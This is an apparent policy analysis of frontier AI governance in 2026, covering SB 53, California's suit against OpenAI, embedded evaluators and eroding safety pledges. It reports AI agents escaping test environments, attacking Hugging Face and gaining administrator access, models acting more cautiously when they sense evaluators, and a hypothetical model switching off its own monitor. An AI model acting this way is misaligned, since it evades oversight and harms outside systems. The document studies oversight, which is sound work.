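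Outside ratings show no general improvement. Of the two latest editions of the AI Safety Index, one came out before SB 53 took effect and one after. Among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, only Meta's overall grade rose between them. This is a poor test of the law's effect because the index changed its methods, and its evidence predates the Commission's power to fine. Still, if SB 53 had greatly changed companies' conduct in its first five months, the ratings would probably have shown it more clearly.

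### An alleged breach of SB 53

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that the company had released the model without them. If the allegation is true, OpenAI violated SB 53 by breaking a published commitment.

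OpenAI denied this, telling Fortune it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and that the model had been through its full testing and governance process. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The state has not publicly found a breach.

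The allegation is hard to judge because it depends on what OpenAI meant by the sentence. An ambiguous rule is easy to interpret in favour of a launch when the model is ready, and doing so often enough would become normalisation of deviance. The ambiguity could equally have been a drafting mistake that nobody noticed until the rule first applied. The record of what staff thought the sentence meant before February would help distinguish these explanations, and SB 53 gives an investigator a legal reason to ask for it.

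When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, no Californian law on frontier models made the omission an offence. A similar omission today could lead to a penalty. That threat may already be making companies check releases against their frameworks more carefully, though outsiders would see little evidence of it.

### Signatories of the EU Code compared with Meta

Meta refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the French developer Mistral signed all of it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. If the chapter had a strong effect, its signatories should do better than Meta on governance a year later.

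Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got better governance grades than Meta in the July 2026 index. But signing the Code doesn't guarantee a good grade, since xAI received an F for governance and Mistral failed overall. Anthropic and OpenAI were also ahead of Meta before they signed, so their lead may reflect which companies find the Code easy to accept more than any effect of signing it.

The incidents of 2026 don't show that signatories did better either. Meta, which hadn't signed the Code, publicly disclosed its model's breach well before Google, a signatory, disclosed its own. Google may have told the Commission earlier in confidence, if the Code's definition of a serious incident covered its case.

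Meta is also a poor control group because the AI Act and SB 53 bind it even though it hasn't signed the Code. Signing mainly changes how a company proves compliance with the Act and how much extra information the Commission may request. A better test would compare results from the same staff surveys at signatories and at Meta, before and after August 2025, but no such surveys are public.

### How far California has got with implementation

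On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a long study of SB 53's implementation led by Scott Singer. It describes the law as a response to a dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong policies, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence about it, and gives government bodies a way to check their claims. On this view, the law mainly produces information for later laws, and it would be unfair to expect it to have transformed any company's culture in a year.

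Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs stronger ways to evaluate models, more complete reporting of serious incidents, and a way to deal with AI systems that could fully automate AI research. They also consider several basic questions unsettled, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The law's duties took effect 94 days after Newsom signed it, but when Ziosi and colleagues wrote, 407 days and more than five release cycles after the signing, the state was still working out what good compliance would look like.

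This matters for norms because staff need to know what a practice is before they can expect it of one another. A company that doesn't know how much detail the state wants will probably write its framework for lawyers first. Ziosi and colleagues expect the early choices to shape California's handling of AI risk for years.

The report's list of contributors shows how small this field is. One writer has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another to Anthropic. A member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI. People who know the law's purpose firsthand may help a company take it seriously, but they may also help it find the least demanding interpretation. Regulators will often be dealing with former colleagues.

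### Changes made before a law binds

Companies can prepare for a law before it takes effect, so comparing their conduct just before and just after that date may miss most of the law's effect. Anthropic published its SB 53 framework before the law took effect. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 came after the California law took effect but before the Commission's enforcement powers began. A developer that starts training a model in one year and sells it in the next also has to consider the rules that will apply at release.

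Companies can respond to a law before it is enforced, so it can influence them sooner than its timeline suggests. If OpenAI restored manipulation to its frameworks because it expected enforcement in August 2026, the law changed the company's written policy before any official could impose a fine. The EU's long delay may even have helped by giving companies time to build a process instead of writing a document in a hurry.

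It can also make the law look more effective than it is. The leading developers had safety frameworks before SB 53, and the law largely requires what they were doing voluntarily. For them, the law may keep those practices from weakening. That would be valuable, but a before-and-after comparison can't detect it because nothing visible changes.

A company that expects a law can also try to change it. Winshell reports lobbying over SB 53, which was probably cheaper than reorganising a research division. A company can also trim its promises before a law makes them binding. To judge how a developer is responding to an expected law, outsiders could compare what it wrote in its framework with what it asked legislators to remove from the bill.

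### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The state's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 is the first by any state over the agent attacks, according to Reuters. It is also unusual in blaming company culture. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development first. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

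The California Attorney General supports the claim about culture with several more specific allegations:

- OpenAI left out or removed, during training and experiments, protections that it builds into its public models, although it knew the models could be deceptive and destructive.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's systems.
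- It broke its own internal policies and went on testing despite evidence that its security could not contain the models.
- Its agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

The third allegation would be the most damaging if the state proved it, because continuing to test despite such evidence could be normalisation of deviance. The second is more ambiguous. The state's wording, "ignored or missed", could describe a careless company or a careful one with poor monitoring tools. Removing safeguards during research can be legitimate, since a developer needs to know what a model can do without them. The question is then whether the test environment was secure enough.

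Bonta has called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but the state says it can't tell because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

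#### The legal basis and the orders sought

A poor safety culture isn't illegal in itself, so the state bases its case on two much older laws. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how safely it tests its models, and that it allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

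OpenAI could therefore lose without any finding about its culture, for example if a court decided that its public statements were misleading. It could also be liable even if it showed that most of its researchers were careful. The allegation about culture is meant to explain why the attack was foreseeable.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test and develop its models safely. It also wants the company to restore money or property gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting every misled customer as a violation would make the total far larger. Either way, the testing order and having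 to give up profits are most likely to change what managers do.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he listed the company's steps since July, including detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest significantly more in intervening when models misbehave.

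Part of this reply is fair. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches, which suggests the weakness lies at least partly in how the whole industry tests its models. But that doesn't answer the allegation, since several companies could share the same bad priorities. Improvements after July also don't show what the culture was like before. The two sides disagree more sharply over disclosure. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlights the state's claim that OpenAI obstructed its investigation, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to. The court may have to settle this early, because the state needs OpenAI's records to prove much of the rest.

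#### How fast a lawsuit can work

Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena came 78 days after the attack ended, which is exactly one average release cycle. The lawsuit followed 48 days later.

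A final judgment could take far longer. California counties and cities sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in 2000, also under public nuisance law, and settled in 2019. That is an extreme case, and a judge can order temporary measures within weeks if the state asks and shows an urgent need. But at the ordinary pace of litigation, OpenAI could release many leading models before a court decides whether it tested its July 2026 models safely.

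The case may be useful sooner as a source of evidence, because litigation could produce emails, test records and sworn testimony about what staff knew in June and who decided to continue. Unlike a published framework, this evidence can show whether a safety practice was really a norm.

California's lawsuit could also lead AI developers to write less down. The state's evidence includes OpenAI's own count of more than 80 episodes, its disclosure about suppressed monitoring alerts and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that it's safer not to keep such a count. Since the 1970s, the US has dealt with a similar problem in aviation by letting pilots report their own unintentional violations to NASA, in confidence and usually without a penalty from the FAA. An equivalent for AI developers would protect honest reporting,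 but if drafted too broadly, it would also protect the conduct that California says it is suing over.

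## Whether outside supervisors can act within one release cycle

A government that already has a suitable power can act without a new law or a court judgment. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, including access by the company's foreign employees in the United States. Huxiu's *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026), from a Chinese business news site, reports that the government had halted Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and had then let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to some cyber-defence bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. All this happened within 18 days of Fable 5's release on 9 June, less than a quarter of OpenAI's average 78-day release cycle.

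The government acted fast, but its action had little to do with safety culture. Officials mainly feared that foreign armed forces and intelligence services would use the models, and they gave companies no clear standard to meet. OpenAI gave the government its list of partners for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 and got gentler treatment, which Huxiu attributes to its willingness to cooperate. A developer could conclude that it should stay on good terms with officials, but its engineers would not learn which tests to run more carefully.

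Supervisors can affect how a company builds its models only if they see the work in progress and have some power over what happens next.

### Testing before release

Outside testers receive a nearly finished model, try to make it do dangerous things and report what they find. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute do this with the developer's consent. A US executive order of June 2026 called for voluntary government access to new models but did not make developers wait for approval, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*. Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, Kumari reported in November in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

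A tester's finding can inform a launch decision within days, because managers are already about to make that decision. But testers usually can't require the company to do anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), says outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as agreed standards and a duty to fix what the tests find.

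By this stage, employees may have been using the model for weeks, and extending the test doesn't stop them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that holding models back for testing does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies.

Testers may also see more careful behaviour than customers will. In August 2026, Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical, though the effects were small on average. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the user. Newer ones do not, which makes the problem harder to spot.

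Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Elon Musk wants competitors to test one another's models. Either plan could make tests more consistent, but testing would still come near the end of development.

### Embedded evaluators

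An embedded evaluator can see problems much earlier. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators desks, badges and the right to publish their main findings without editorial control by Anthropic. Sam Altman soon promised similar access at OpenAI. Anthropic announced 33 days after Amodei's pledge that a team from METR had started work, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations 65 days after the pledge. Both companies had therefore begun to act on their promises within one release cycle.

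METR's arrangement at Anthropic and Apollo Research's at OpenAI delivered different things, which the table compares. The table draws on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and thezvi.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
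| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and behaviour the monitors flagged |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff it has not pre-approved |
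| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo is to check four claims: that training did not reward models for working against OpenAI's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The other three organisations are METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which plans to monitor training runs by analysing models' internals. This is probably the closest any of the four will come to supervising a run as it happens.

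METR published its earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack 36 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, so outsiders with good access can finish serious work in less than half a release cycle.

The restrictions on talking to staff are the worst part of OpenAI's programme. Only two of the four organisations seem able to speak to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Apollo can publish information based on what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. But after OpenAI dismissed staff who dealt with METR, even pre-approved employees may be careful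 about what they say.

Employees appear to have a lot to disclose. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

Not every evaluator at Anthropic has METR's rights either. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators who have seen the evidence to report their conclusions because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety.

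Outsiders therefore have to trust the evaluators. METR's report of 5 November on the pace of research at Anthropic shows the difficulty, although it began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that heavy redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He thought the full version would be commercially damaging and would show competitors how to go faster. Not wanting to speed up competitors is a good reason for redactions, but a company could also use it to hide something embarrassing.

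None of these evaluators can order a company to do anything. They can persuade managers, and if that fails they can publish.

### Continuous audit

The fullest plan for outside supervision, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), came before the pledges. It proposes that private auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. Depending on the audit, they might interview staff and see governance records, model internals, training processes and the allocation of computing power.

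The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors have more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and assess risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

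METR's access at Anthropic seems to have several features of Level 2, while Apollo's examination of four agreed claims looks closer to Level 1. Several contributors to the paper work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, so they know the practical difficulties of auditing but also stand to gain from more of it.

An audit of a frontier model can go out of date in days or weeks. The paper therefore proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that a conclusion lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. Automated monitoring would cover things that change constantly, such as software settings. It might have caught the configuration error that let an OpenAI research model onto the internet in September. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a special review, and auditors would periodically assess governance and safety culture in depth.

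Culture usually changes slowly enough for periodic assessment, but one event can reveal a lot about it. If a developer fires a critic or releases a model without the required sign-off, an auditor shouldn't wait for the next scheduled visit.

A lapsed audit conclusion has no effect unless the company needs a valid one to get something it wants. The paper suggests making a valid conclusion a condition of government contracts, and it also recommends that governments decide what insurance must cover. If a contract required a current audit, the developer would have a reason to act on the day the conclusion lapsed, without anyone having to persuade it first.

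### Authority to block training or release

In June 2026 Amodei called for the US government to have the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests. He compared this to how the FAA treats aircraft. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) quotes his warning that Congress can take several years to act.

His November proposals apply earlier in a model's development. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and government authority to block models that testers find unsafe. Ya Libnan reports that this authority would cover training as well as releases. This would close the largest gap in testing before release, because an official could stop a dangerous model before employees used it to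 build the next one.

Such an official could issue an order within days but would depend on others for the evidence. An agency with only one drastic power may also hesitate to use it on an early warning, when the facts are least certain and acting would do the most good. The power to demand another test or a two-week delay might be more useful.

There are also constitutional objections. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits and could threaten free expression. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to protect free speech either way. A power with written standards and a quick appeal would partly address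 both concerns and improve on what happened in June.

No federal law grants this power. The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary, but the companies that signed it promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. thezvi finds it plausible that OpenAI's November agreements keep that promise, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The government's deadline for hiring auditors, 31 December, falls 93 days, or 1.2 release cycles, after the signing.

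The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require developers to embed outside evaluators. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. Congress had passed neither bill eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, a period of almost exactly one release cycle.

Democrats take control of both houses in January, so Parekh (2026), in *AI*, considers the rules for 2027 undecided. The president could still veto a bill, and his administration has been sceptical of the dangers that the companies describe. Ough also suggests that voluntary evaluators might deter legislators from acting. If so, the September pledges could delay the law that would give evaluators some power.

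### A finding in week three

A hypothetical developer has an 11-week release cycle. It finishes training a model at the end of week 5, lets employees use it from week 6, gives it to outside testers at the start of week 10 and releases it at the end of week 11. At the end of week 3, an engineer records that the partly trained model can switch off its own monitor, but her managers do nothing.

An embedded evaluator reads the record and takes a week to confirm it. Outside testers can't see the record, but find the same problem during their first week with the model. An annual auditor starts an average of 26 weeks after the record is made and needs another four weeks to report.

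| Arrangement | When managers hear from the outsider | Time before release | What managers can still change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluator | End of week 4 | 7 weeks | The rest of training, internal use and the release |
| Testing before release | End of week 10 | 1 week | The release date and the safeguards around a finished model |
| Annual audit | End of week 33, on average | None; 22 weeks after release | Later models |

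The auditor's annual report arrives, on average, on the day the developer releases its third model. It would arrive before the first release only if the audit began within four weeks of the engineer's discovery, and the chance of that is 4 in 52, or about 8%.

The embedded evaluator's six-week advantage over the testers depends on managers accepting her finding. Suppose they reject it, she spends four weeks writing a public report, and the company spends two weeks on redactions. The public then gets the report at the end of week ten, with one week left.

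If she could instead take the finding to a regulator with blocking powers, and the regulator needed 18 days, the longest the June episode could have taken, the order would come in week seven. By then, employees would have used the model for about a week and a half. Stopping it before any internal use would require either a decision from the regulator within a week or a rule that internal use can't begin while a serious finding is unresolved. The rule would be better because nobody would use the model while the finding was being disputed.

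### Too few auditors, and who pays them

METR's team at Anthropic is small for an audit of a frontier developer. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team.

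In the week-three example, the evaluator was lucky to read the right record immediately. If her team had only a 10% chance of noticing it each week, its chance of noticing it in the eight weeks left before release would be 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. With a 20% weekly chance, that would rise to 83%. More auditors would therefore help a good deal, even if they still missed most things in any given week.

Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Evaluators will take longer to gain experience than to get funding, and a frontier developer's competitors often want to hire the people best qualified to audit it.

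Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. In Krywko's article, Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls giving evaluators desks and badges inside the company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo worries that evaluators who go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them, but he also says auditors mainly need access to people. Evaluators who keep their distance will miss what employees would tell a colleague, so rotating evaluators seems better than keeping them out of the office.

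Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose an oversight body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation. A simpler first step would be for a regulator to approve the evaluator, as the NRC did at Millstone.

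### Rules that favour incumbents

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, especially if they sell only one family of models. He thinks the same rules would not work at all for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

Exempting developers with low revenue from most duties, as SB 53 does, would answer Sacks's objection. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models, since people can download some of them and remove their safeguards. Including small developers would address that danger but not Sacks's objection. A rule based on what a model can do would be fairer than one based on revenue, though someone would have to test the small models first.

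His objection is stronger for newcomers trying to reach the frontier, who would have to pay for audits and wait for approvals that Anthropic and OpenAI did without as they grew. The public could pay for a newcomer's first audits, which would probably cost little compared with training a frontier model. Compensating a small company for a delay would be harder. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei presents his five principles as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules. If states add to the minimum, small companies will have more sets of rules to follow.

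### Norms, or conduct under observation

If engineers follow a practice because six evaluators sit nearby, supervision has changed their conduct but perhaps not their norms. That may be enough to prevent an accident in the current release cycle. The factory trials suggest that supervised conduct can also be a first step toward changing norms.

Evaluators give staff many chances to see how managers respond to a warning. If an evaluator reports a fault and managers delay the internal launch for a fortnight, engineers who had already found the fault will probably report the next one sooner. They will also notice if managers instead spend that fortnight arguing over redactions.

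Evaluators could look for a norm by comparing work that staff expected them to read with work that staff didn't expect them to read. They could count the failed tests each team recorded in the month before the evaluators arrived, or pick old launch decisions at random and check who objected and what happened next. Messages between employees would be the best source, but at OpenAI the evaluators can't read them.

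## How safety gains are lost between releases

A developer can follow a safety practice for one release but not the next. Staff may get used to skipping it, pressure from a competitor may make it harder to keep, or the people who maintained it may leave. NASA's shuttle programme shows that staff can get used to skipping safety practices even after a fatal accident.

### Challenger, Columbia and the harmless exception

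Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle accident that killed seven astronauts on 28 January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets, and its designers assumed hot gas would never damage them. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, calculated that the seal still had a margin of safety, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The damage recurred on later flights, and each safe return gave them more evidence that the risk was acceptable.

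Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules before the Challenger launch, although many people believed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Each decision seemed reasonable compared with the previous one, so the limit of acceptable damage moved a little at a time. On the eve of the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. NASA's managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The engineers in effect had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally someone had to prove that it was safe.

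NASA then redesigned the joint, which never caused another accident, and set up a new safety office. But staff again grew used to a known fault, this time in a different part. The shuttle's fuel tank was not supposed to shed debris, yet insulating foam broke off on most flights, and staff came to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit *Columbia*'s wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on its return.

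In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the *Challenger* accident. The 87 safe flights in the 17 years between the two accidents had made the foam breaking off the fuel tank look harmless. Nobody knows when NASA's staff lost whatever they had learned in 1986. The redesigned booster joint outlasted those lessons, which is a point in favour of the automatic controls OpenAI built in 2026.

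Normalisation of deviance probably depends more on how many exceptions pass without harm than on how many years go by. NASA took more than four years to fly the 24 missions before *Challenger*'s last, but an AI developer can do hundreds of training and evaluation runs between two releases. Suppose each run without monitoring has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious incident. A team that skips monitoring 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no serious incident, and it might take that as good evidence that monitoring was unnecessary.

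*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as its Sol models. The new monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. They add roughly 20% to the computing power needed for every run, including the great majority where nothing goes wrong. In a year or two, someone will very likely suggest using less computing power to monitor runs that everyone considers safe.

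AI developers may already be treating one model's test results as good enough for the next. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said it had done additional ones. She suspects that the update ran on an entirely new model, an inference from Google's release of Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. If Google did run the extra tests, its only failure was not publishing them.

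The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerns the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A table in the framework lists safeguards against misalignment as a requirement for models with High cyber capability that the company uses internally on a large scale. It mentions long-range autonomy only in the next column, which describes the risk. This favours the Midas Project's reading, though a hurried reader could take the autonomy condition to cover both columns. Gallagher adds that OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. Because nobody can measure it well, OpenAI could easily claim the same exemption for its next model.

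### How competition changes the rules

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy promised that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would have certain safeguards in place or pause. In February 2026 the company dropped the promise to pause. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

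Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic alone to slow down, so the people running the tests had a reason to find that it hadn't. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department gave way to similar pressure when it changed the assumptions in its model. Karnofsky says the pressure at Anthropic was real, but he does not believe that the company made unreasonable judgements.

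If he is right, dropping the pledge may have made Anthropic's tests more honest. But the same reasoning would justify dropping any rule as soon as it becomes burdensome. Anthropic could have relieved the pressure and kept the pledge by letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, though it would still have been the only developer that had to stop.

Anthropic began holding back Mythos in the same month that it weakened its rule, so its conduct did not get worse. But its leaders could have released Mythos without breaking a promise.

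Other companies besides Anthropic also retreated. In December 2025, METR counted eight companies whose policies set conditions for halting development. The AI Safety Index later judged the pledges of four of these companies to be weakened or void.

OpenAI had written its response to competition into its framework in advance. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, and three conditions then apply:

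- The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must announce publicly that it is making the adjustment.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, refusing them the same help prevents less harm. This makes some sense for misuse, but not for the danger that a company's own agents escape, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's agents any safer to run. The third condition is also weaker than it sounds, because if the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be the more careful of the two. The first condition is therefore important, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had been met.

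The clause dates from April 2025 and is probably still in effect. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published two weeks later, still applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by the start of December.

That version also says OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level in September, before OpenAI had updated the framework, and the company set out the safeguards for it in a blog post instead. This broke no promise, since OpenAI had stated only an expectation.

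xAI kept its rule and made an exception. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

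xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it falls below the limit only if it is a rate of lying. A score one point under the limit may be a coincidence, or xAI may have worked on the model until it passed. Either way, a model that lies almost half the time met the standard. Anthropic at least announced that its pledge was gone, whereas anyone reading xAI's framework in the week after its publication would have thought that the limit applied to every model.

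### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* adds that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, and its ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, had recently left. It links the decision to disband the team to the company's planned share sale and to Sam Altman's request that employees cut back on "side quests".

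OpenAI denies the Financial Times story. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said on 18 August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). The spokesperson said that the leaders of research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn the story.

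Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Putting specialists in the teams that build models may help, because they will see problems sooner. It may also leave fewer people whose main job is to compare risks across the company, and a specialist whose manager has a launch date to meet is in a weaker position to object.

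It is mildly reassuring that OpenAI's safety tests still kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market two months after the reorganisation.

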